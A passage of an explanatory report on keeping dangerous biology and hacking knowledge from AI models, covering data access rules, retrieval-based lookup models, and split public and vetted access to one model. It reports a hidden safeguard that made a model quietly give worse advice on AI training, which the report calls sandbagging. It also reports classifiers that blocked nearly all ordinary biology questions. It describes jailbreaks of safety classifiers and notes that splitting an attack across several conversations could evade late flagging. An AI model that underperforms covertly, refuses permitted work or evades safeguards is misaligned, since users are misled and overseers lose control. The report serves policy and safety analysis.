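Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, and say they would have to revise the levels if sequences turn out to be enough. More encouragingly for them, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing a set of viral families mostly hurt the model's performance on those families and not on other viruses, so an ability may be hard to acquire without data on the family in question. Several people worked on both sides of this argument, though. Maiwald co-wrote the companion paper, as did Black and all five colleagues on the Evo 2 test.

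### Open science and poorer countries

Sharing data freely lets biologists check and build on each other's results, and it saves lives in an outbreak. Pannu responds in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced. The *Science* article compares the proposal to the rules that protect patients' privacy, which scientists broadly accept, and says it affects only a "narrow band" of new data (quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists*, 2026). But BDL-1 doesn't look very narrow, since it could include any newly sequenced animal or plant virus.

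The privacy comparison also shows how access controls can go wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to grant access to genetic data, and that scientists find the decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules. The paper criticises existing policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, but it uses the same phrase to define its own levels.

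They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Someone would have to make that decision quickly, before officials know how serious the outbreak is. They also argue that controls could make open models easier to justify, because a developer has less reason to withhold a model's weights if the data needed to misuse it is hard to get.

Researchers in poorer countries could lose more than others, since secure computing is expensive and approval may depend on an institution's reputation. The *Science* article says governments should make sure biosecurity concerns don't exclude these researchers from contributing or benefiting. The companion paper proposes that the US Congress fund a shared secure platform for small laboratories, with user fees possibly covering its running costs. This would more obviously help small American laboratories than those in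 countries with no comparable funding, where even modest fees could keep researchers out.

The plan also depends on other countries adopting similar rules, because data published in one country is available in all of them. Even then, states could collect their own data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that private or state-controlled datasets can give models abilities that outsiders can't easily evaluate. A RAND report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* predicts that access controls will stop some individuals with few resources, but not well-funded groups. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes levels of access to the tools themselves. These could work alongside limits on data, but would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

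Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create the board. They want the NIH, or similar agencies in other countries, to write interim rules if legislators are slow. Pannu and Bloomfield were still arguing for these measures in March 2026, in an interview with Alan Rozenshtein published as *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. In October, Maiwald and colleagues still called them proposals.

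## Keeping knowledge outside the model

Filters, removable modules and restrictions on data limit what a model's weights contain, but a user or a search tool can still put the missing information in the model's prompt. This is a weakness if a developer wants to keep a subject away from the model altogether. Some researchers have made use of it by designing models that look facts up in a database, which the provider can make available to only some users.

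### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues measured the weakness with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 forget-domain papers. They instructed it to write questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with a passage that contained the answer.

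The filtered models did well on the open-book version, where the prompt includes the passage. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it reads about the subject, made them much worse at answering these questions.

No model withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the passage then supplied the facts that the filter had kept out. The two safeguards therefore work best together when users can't change the weights, but users of an open-weight model can.

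### Could a person do the same with a search engine?

O'Brien and colleagues played down this result in a footnote because a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. Their argument holds for the test, since the questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had the abstract. Outside the test, it holds only if the person can find the right passage and knows what to do with it.

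Information kept outside the model can be hard to find, even with a search tool. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made sure that another person could not answer them within ten minutes. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people tried some of these questions using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%. Most searches are much easier than this, but a model that can keep searching for hours could be a real help with the hard ones.

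A filtered model might also be worse at searching. People did about equally well on BrowseComp and on the new LiveBrowseComp questions, which models can't answer from prior knowledge. The LiveBrowseComp paper therefore attributes any drop in a model's score from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp to the missing knowledge. If search agents work partly by checking what they already know, a model trained without virology may not know which technique or author to look for.

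The larger problem for the footnote's argument is that a model that can reason and plan could help a beginner use the passage. A paper describes what worked in one laboratory, but a beginner also has to choose between methods, adapt one to the equipment at hand and work out why it failed. The model could compare twenty papers and suggest what to try next. O'Brien and colleagues' small models answered single questions, so their test didn't measure this kind of help.

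The argument also undermines the case for filtering. The documents the filter removed came from public collections, so a person could have found many of them with a search engine too. Filtering is worthwhile only if a model adds something to the papers it has learned from, such as explanation or advice. A capable model could add much of that to papers in its prompt, though it might do so less well without the background from training on the whole field. The open-book test can't measure that difference, because its questions needed no background.

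O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in keeping knowledge outside models that stay on a provider's servers. The provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users.

### SILO: restricted text in a separate store

Researchers had divided text between a model's weights and a database before this proposal, and one early version was designed to address copyright. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text that was out of copyright or permissively licensed. They put restricted text, such as recent books and news, in a separate datastore that the model used only when making predictions.

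For every token in the restricted text, the datastore holds a list of numbers representing the words that came before it. When the model is about to predict a token, a program finds the stored passages with the most similar preceding words and checks which token came next in each. The final prediction mixes the two sources:

P(y) = λ · P_model(y) + (1 − λ) · P_store(y)

Here y is a possible next token and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In one example, the model had to continue a sentence from the sixth Harry Potter novel about a mass prison breakout. The datastore supplied a similar passage from the fourth novel, in which the next word was "Azkaban".

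Adding the datastore cut the model's average perplexity on eight kinds of text from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, scored 11.3. The datastore closed about 91% of the gap with Pythia but made the model considerably slower.

Min and colleagues also tested the effect of an author withdrawing their work. They measured perplexity on each Harry Potter book with the other six in the datastore, and then without them. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, compared with 17.4 when the model had no datastore. As with FlexOlmo, the guarantee covers the removed text but not its subject, so the weights may still hold facts about Harry Potter from other sources.

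### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) went further in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, training models not to memorise facts that a database could supply. They later changed "Large" in the title to "Limited".

Their database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and 15 August 1769. To build it, they had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on these examples to mark the rest of a three-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text. This produced 54.6 million entries.

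The marking also changes the training text. Before Napoleon's date of birth, for example, it inserts a query for the date and the database's answer. The model trains on the query and on the rest of the sentence, but not on the inserted answer. Its loss is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | all earlier tokens), summed over every position t outside M

where M is the set of positions that hold database answers. The model therefore learns when to ask, what to ask for and how to copy the answer into its sentence, with little pressure to memorise the date. It still learns general facts, such as that people have a birthplace and a mother. When someone uses the model, it writes a query, a program inserts the closest match from the database, and the model continues.

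Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters. When the largest wrote short biographies, 31.9% of its factual claims were correct as measured by FactScore, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. Zhao's models did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tests.

To make the model forget a fact, the developer deletes that fact's entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors, by deleting the entries for 5% of the data. In a statistical test, the resulting model was indistinguishable from one never trained on those authors, and its other abilities did not suffer. NPO, one of the unlearning methods that Jin and colleagues tried, reduced general ability in the same experiment. Invented authors are an easy case because no other text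 mentions them. A real fact may also appear in sentences that the marking missed.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that builds control over individual sources into the network instead of using a database.

### What stays in the weights

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written queries with the model's internal activity, which the program compares directly with the database's entries. The entries are short texts, so they don't have to fit the form of entity, relation and value. The largest model has 360 million parameters and trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. Feldman and colleagues tested it with the database on and off, and also tested an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

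| Test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (lesser-known people and things) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

With the database on, the model scores about the same on SimpleQA as GPT-4o mini, a far more capable model. Its score drops when the database is off, and Feldman and colleagues conclude from this that the training moved factual knowledge out of the weights.

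For access control, it is more useful to compare the ordinary model with the one whose database is turned off. With its database off, the model scored half as much as the ordinary model on trivia and nearly as much on PopQA, and it wrote more accurate biographies. Some of these answers are probably guesses, and an ordinary model this small knows little to begin with, so the difference might be clearer in a larger model. But the results don't support the claim that the weights contain no knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some knowledge remains in their models.

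The design is also a poor safeguard for open-weight models. To add a new collection of text, a user only has to mark its facts and run the model over it once. Someone could connect a virology database this way without fine-tuning. It is unclear how well a database of short facts can hold practical skill, such as knowing why an experiment failed.

### One question in a hospital and in public

Suppose a hospital and a public health website use the same lookup model. The website's public database has general information about medicines, and the hospital's database has patient records. Someone asks, "Can Anna Keller take ibuprofen for her back?"

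When Keller's doctor asks about ibuprofen, the hospital's login system sends the patient database a list of the records the doctor may read. The model requests Keller's current medicines, and the database returns "warfarin", a drug that prevents blood clots. The model then requests warfarin's interactions with ibuprofen from the public database, which returns "higher risk of bleeding". The model answers that Keller should avoid ibuprofen.

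When a visitor to the public website asks, the same model makes the same first request, but the search covers only the public database and finds no entry for Keller. The model can explain that ibuprofen is risky for people who take certain blood thinners, but no prompt can get it to reveal whether Keller takes one, because her record never reaches the model.

Existing lookup models would not do this reliably. Feldman and colleagues found that their model often failed to look up information when it needed to, and forcing lookups raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Incorrect retrievals caused most of its errors on PopQA. In the hospital example, a search that can't use Anna Keller's record might return the closest permitted match, which could be about another Keller. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by rejecting matches below a set similarity.

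A search engine normally ranks documents by relevance without checking who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested this on systems where several organisations share one model. Searches without a permission check exposed another organisation's data in 98–100% of their probes. They eliminated these leaks by returning a document d to user u only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

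where q is the query, θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access rule.

A system should check permissions before text reaches the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of systems that keep knowledge outside the model, finds that late checks are far riskier than early ones. In one study it covers, enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leaks from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only about two leaks. In another, an AI filter that judged what each role should see did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter, with an F1 score of 0.89 against 0.93–0.94. A fixed rule is also easier to verify than a model's judgement.

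Arceo and Narsing point out that their method protects only what enters the prompt. A model can still reveal what it learned in pretraining. The method can therefore protect Keller's record with an ordinary model, as long as nobody trained that model on hospital records. Models learn virology from public text, so to restrict it the developer also has to keep it out of the weights.

### Other ways in

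Even with perfect permissions on the database, the knowledge can reach the model by other routes, such as tools. Arceo and Narsing warn that AI agents often use tools with their own access rights instead of the user's, so an agent could open Keller's record for someone who may not read it. The provider can prevent this by checking the user's rights at every tool call. A web search tool needs a different control, because virology papers are open to everyone. The provider would have to block certain results or turn the tool off.

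Information can also leak through memory saved between sessions. If the system saves the note "Keller takes warfarin" after the doctor's conversation and later loads it for a receptionist, it never queries the database, so the database's access controls don't apply. Saved notes therefore need the same permissions as the records they came from. The system has to check those permissions each time it loads a note, since even the doctor may have lost access after moving to another department.

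Someone could also copy the database. Many databases store each text as a list of numbers for searching, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research that recovered most of the original text from such lists. The lists therefore need as much protection as the documents themselves.

Uploaded files bypass the database. This hardly matters for Keller's record, since anyone who can upload it already has it. A user who uploads a virology paper, however, may still need help to apply it, as in the search engine argument. The provider can screen uploads or add circuit breaking, but screening has to separate dangerous material from a lot of ordinary biology.

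A model can also get the same knowledge from other models' answers. If the public assistant can pass questions to the hospital's assistant, the reply arrives as ordinary text with no record of who may read it. The hospital can prevent this leak by requiring every request to include the original user's permissions. Neither organisation can stop a user from asking another company's model about virology and pasting in the answer.

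## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of access

Lookup models keep sensitive facts in a database so that the provider can decide who may use them. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can more simply leave everything in the weights and control which requests the model answers. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 is open only to vetted partners. The two cost the same and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), have the same weights.

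Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor what people ask Fable 5 to do. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Another classifier checks for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers as training data. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards.

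### Why Anthropic split the model

In April, Anthropic limited an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations because it was so good at hacking. Mythos 5 is even better at hacking. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual protections missing. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

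Biology was harder to judge. Under its risk policy, Anthropic assesses whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 falls short of this, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence against that decision came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Six teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three did better than every team that had one. This result is hard to dismiss, although six teams are too few to show that the model made up for missing expertise.

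For years Anthropic had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says this may no longer be enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and the models have become better at practical science. Because the company also wanted to release the model quickly, it chose safeguards that it knew were too broad and planned to narrow them later.

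### One question about a virus

Suppose a biologist is developing a gene therapy that uses adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus that can carry genes into cells. She gives Fable 5 a list of changes to the virus's outer shell and asks which versions will still assemble.

At launch, this question would almost certainly have triggered the biology classifier. In Anthropic's own apps, the system then reruns the question on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The biologist sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to help text quoted by Constellation Research. The conversation stays on Opus until she switches back. If she uses Anthropic's programming interface instead, she gets a refusal with a reason, unless she has set up a fallback model.

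Now suppose Anthropic has admitted her to its access programme for biologists. She sends the same question to the same weights, but her account has different safeguards, so the model answers it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same knowledge of AAV, so the gap between the public and the vetted user comes from the classifier's decision and the account's permissions.

For hacking, Anthropic makes that decision in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also used a quick first check, to reduce how much text a slower classifier had to review. Unlike mistakes by that filter, which change what the model learns, a mistake by this system affects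 a single conversation.

### How large the gap is

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) states that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That is fair for hacking, judging by the Firefox test, but less so for biology. On virology questions with images, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.221 for human experts.

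Anthropic also tested the models on a task close to the biologist's question. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of an AAV shell, and the models estimated each variant's chance of assembling. Mythos 5 did best, but every model tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward, including Opus 4.8, outperformed a simple use of ESM-2, the protein model whose design Maiwald and colleagues used in their filtering experiments. The biologist would probably get a useful answer from Opus 4.8, though a less reliable one than from Mythos 5.

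Routing therefore creates a gap only as large as the difference between the two models. Opus 4.8 also has plenty of virology in its weights and relies on its own safeguards against the most dangerous questions. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* performed near chance when the researchers scored answers separately.

The fallback model also has to stay weak. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows that Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, outperforms Mythos 5.1 on two tests of hacking and one of protein design. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, to vetted users only, on 1 September, three weeks before Opus 5.5. If Anthropic always sent flagged questions to its newest Opus model, the public would soon get abilities that the company had recently withheld. Fable 5.2 instead sends hacking questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5. As long as these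 fallback models stay the same, the gap between them and Mythos will grow with each new version of Mythos.

### Who gets in

Anthropic first offered Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it runs in consultation with the US government for organisations that defend important software. It planned to give biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Giving each group only the extra abilities it needs follows the principle of least privilege. GRAM has the same aim, but uses separate modules in the weights.

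Anthropic's September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes two access programmes. The Cyber Verification Program, for defensive security work, was already taking applications. The Life Sciences Verification Program, for professional research and development, was not yet doing so, though Anthropic had enrolled its first participants together with the US government. Only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time. By the release of version 5.2, researchers and security teams could apply for the newest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

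These checks supply some of the context that a request lacks, since a verified employer makes a harmless purpose more likely. They don't rule out a harmful purpose, because an approved laboratory can have a malicious employee or lose a password.

### What blocking cost biologists

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, because most people use the model for other things. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions concerned biology and the classifier rerouted 29 of them, the overall rate would be 2.9%, but the rate for biology sessions would be 97%.

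The real rate for biology was probably also very high. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier caught ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, as well as clinical work by healthcare professionals. AI researchers quickly objected to the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The rerouting was awkward because Anthropic was promoting the new model's skill in drug discovery while sending the public's questions on the subject to an older model.

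In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for patients, students and clinicians. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, as the AAV question would. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

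It is hard to avoid blocking some legitimate work, because useful and dangerous biology overlap. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that allowed all such work would also allow a dangerous project described in the same terms.

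The safeguards changed several times between June and the autumn.

| Public version | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Almost everything goes to Opus 4.8 | Finding and exploiting software flaws goes to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 from 1 July | No change | Stricter classifier, which flags more harmless coding |
| Fable 5 from 7 August | Health and school questions allowed; professional research goes to Opus 5 | No change announced |
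| Fable 5.1 | No change | Finding flaws allowed; writing attacks and testing systems by attacking them go to an Opus model |
| Fable 5.2 | Flagged questions go to Opus 5 | Flagged questions go to Opus 4.8 |

The safeguards also hinder programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding with little human help, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The difference must come from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic says that the new cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often than before. Part of this reduction comes from the decision to let the public search for software flaws, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

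Users can see when they are getting a weaker model, but not every safeguard was visible at launch. The original system card described one that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to build leading AI models, and a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion says that users would not see it. Someone designing a training run could have received poor advice without knowing that better advice was available, which amounts to sandbagging. Two days after launch, Anthropic announced in a revised system card that it had changed this safeguard, and such requests now go openly to an Opus model.

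### Getting past the classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. For Fable 5, the most serious kind would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan offered rewards for finding one. In a public contest, people attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. Two jailbreaks worked on single tasks, both among the simpler ones. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

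The contest rules made attacks harder than they would be in practice. Participants couldn't automate their attempts through the programming interface, or go back a step and try something else after being blocked. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one.

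Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best testers, but not to be perfect. It plans to detect successful jailbreaks and update its defences before anyone can use the jailbreaks widely. To help with this, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it normally deletes immediately. Many of these customers disliked the policy, and Anthropic is now introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers.

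The safeguards can also flag an attack late in a long task. In a test where models try to write attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic reports that, in its cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. But a classifier that takes many turns to recognise an attack has to flag it before the model produces anything useful to the attacker, which may be harder when the attacker splits the work between several conversations.

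### Nineteen days offline

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

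The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* also gives a jailbreak as the government's reason, but says the government discovered it. Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. It says Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, closing off Fable 5 did little to limit attackers, who could have used one of the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

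Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Some US organisations regained it after the government approved this on 26 June, but DIGIT reported that Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

The episode is unusual among the cases here because a government, rather than the developer or an attacker, changed who could use the model. It could do this within a day because the weights were on company servers. No order could have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. But in stopping a possible attacker, officials also cut off the defenders and researchers whom the access programmes are supposed to serve.

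### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar split in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking on the company's own scale, one step above "High". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI plans to give more users access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

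The main difference for a blocked user is that Astra refuses, while Fable 5 routes the request to a model that can often still help. Refusing is simpler and avoids having to keep an older model weak enough to be a safe substitute. Routing reduces the harm to legitimate users who are blocked by mistake, so a company can block more requests. This may be partly why Anthropic was willing to block nearly all of biology at launch, since a model that refused outright to explain a blood test would have been much harder to sell.

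### Compared with removing the knowledge

For a company that keeps its weights private, controlling access is much easier than removing knowledge. Anthropic needed only one training run for the main model, and vetted biologists get its full ability, whereas the expert versions of some modular models lost some ability. Anthropic can also correct mistakes quickly, as it did when it loosened the biology safeguards within two months by retraining a small classifier. A developer whose data filter had removed too much medical text would have to teach the model what it had missed or retrain it from scratch.

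Data filtering is weakest when the user pastes the missing information into the prompt. Classifiers also help here, because they check the prompt and can block the request. They can also restrict skills such as hacking, which Kimi K3.1 Pro largely kept despite Moonshot's filtering.

These benefits require continuing work, whereas filtering training data requires almost none once training is over. Anthropic has to screen every request for as long as it offers the model, respond to new jailbreaks and decide who gets access. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

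A failure also has worse consequences than it would with a filtered model. Someone who defeats the safeguards gets the model's full ability at once, while an attacker on a filtered model would have to collect fine-tuning data first. And the approach can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can run it without the classifiers.

Theft of the weights would have the same effect as a release. Anthropic writes that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it doesn't believe such states are prioritising this. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, every data centre that serves Fable 5 to the public also has to protect the weights of Mythos 5. If the public model lacked the dangerous knowledge, the company could keep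 the complete one on a few heavily guarded machines.

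## How long a lead over other developers lasts

Withholding a subject from a model, even if done well, offers protection only until another developer releases a comparable model that includes the subject. How soon that happens depends on the lag between developers, which researchers mostly measure by comparing open-weight models with closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day d from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available, O, and compared it with F(t), the best model of any kind on each earlier date t. The lag on day d is

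lag(d) = d − (the latest t at which F(t) was not significantly better than O)

The average was four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model can count as having caught up when it is probably still worse. The researchers randomly resample the benchmark results many times, recalculate the scores each time, and count the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. If they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

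For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, scored 153.5, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores could be off by several points. By the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 may have been level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with a later model.

The newest figures, from December 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days older. A month later no open model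 had scored higher, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day between releases, so release-day figures show it at its smallest.

Both methods measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93-day gap is the time since closed models reached 337. Someone preparing for the spread of a new ability needs a forecast of when open models will reach 368.

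### What the scores leave out

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, perhaps for this reason, so its estimate of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Adjusting a four-month estimate by that factor would give nearly eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

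The leading companies also have models they haven't released to the public. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026 and did not release a model in its class to the public until June. Measuring a lead from the first public model therefore starts the count about two months late for abilities of that kind.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, either. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. It also says that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, can do many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for. If both claims are right, the practical gap has shrunk more since early 2025 than the scores suggest.

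Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. Researchers often test open models through hosting companies, and according to the LessWrong analysis, a model scores lower if the company runs it badly.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That gap looks much wider than 368 to 337 on Artificial Analysis' other index. The company had recently changed the main index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, such as one that checks for made-up answers.

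### Hacking and biology

The average lag over many subjects is a poor guide to the lag in any one of them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurements of the lag in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released that June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

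The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill or loses track of the long task. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

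AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At list prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although the DeepSeek model was clearly weaker.

None of this shows how fast open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that were much better at hacking than anything before them. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks ten weeks later.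 But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

GLM-5.3, from August, came closer. In Anthropic's tests, it wrote working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On another test, it took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. These results suggest a lag of about four months, less than Amodei's lowest estimate.

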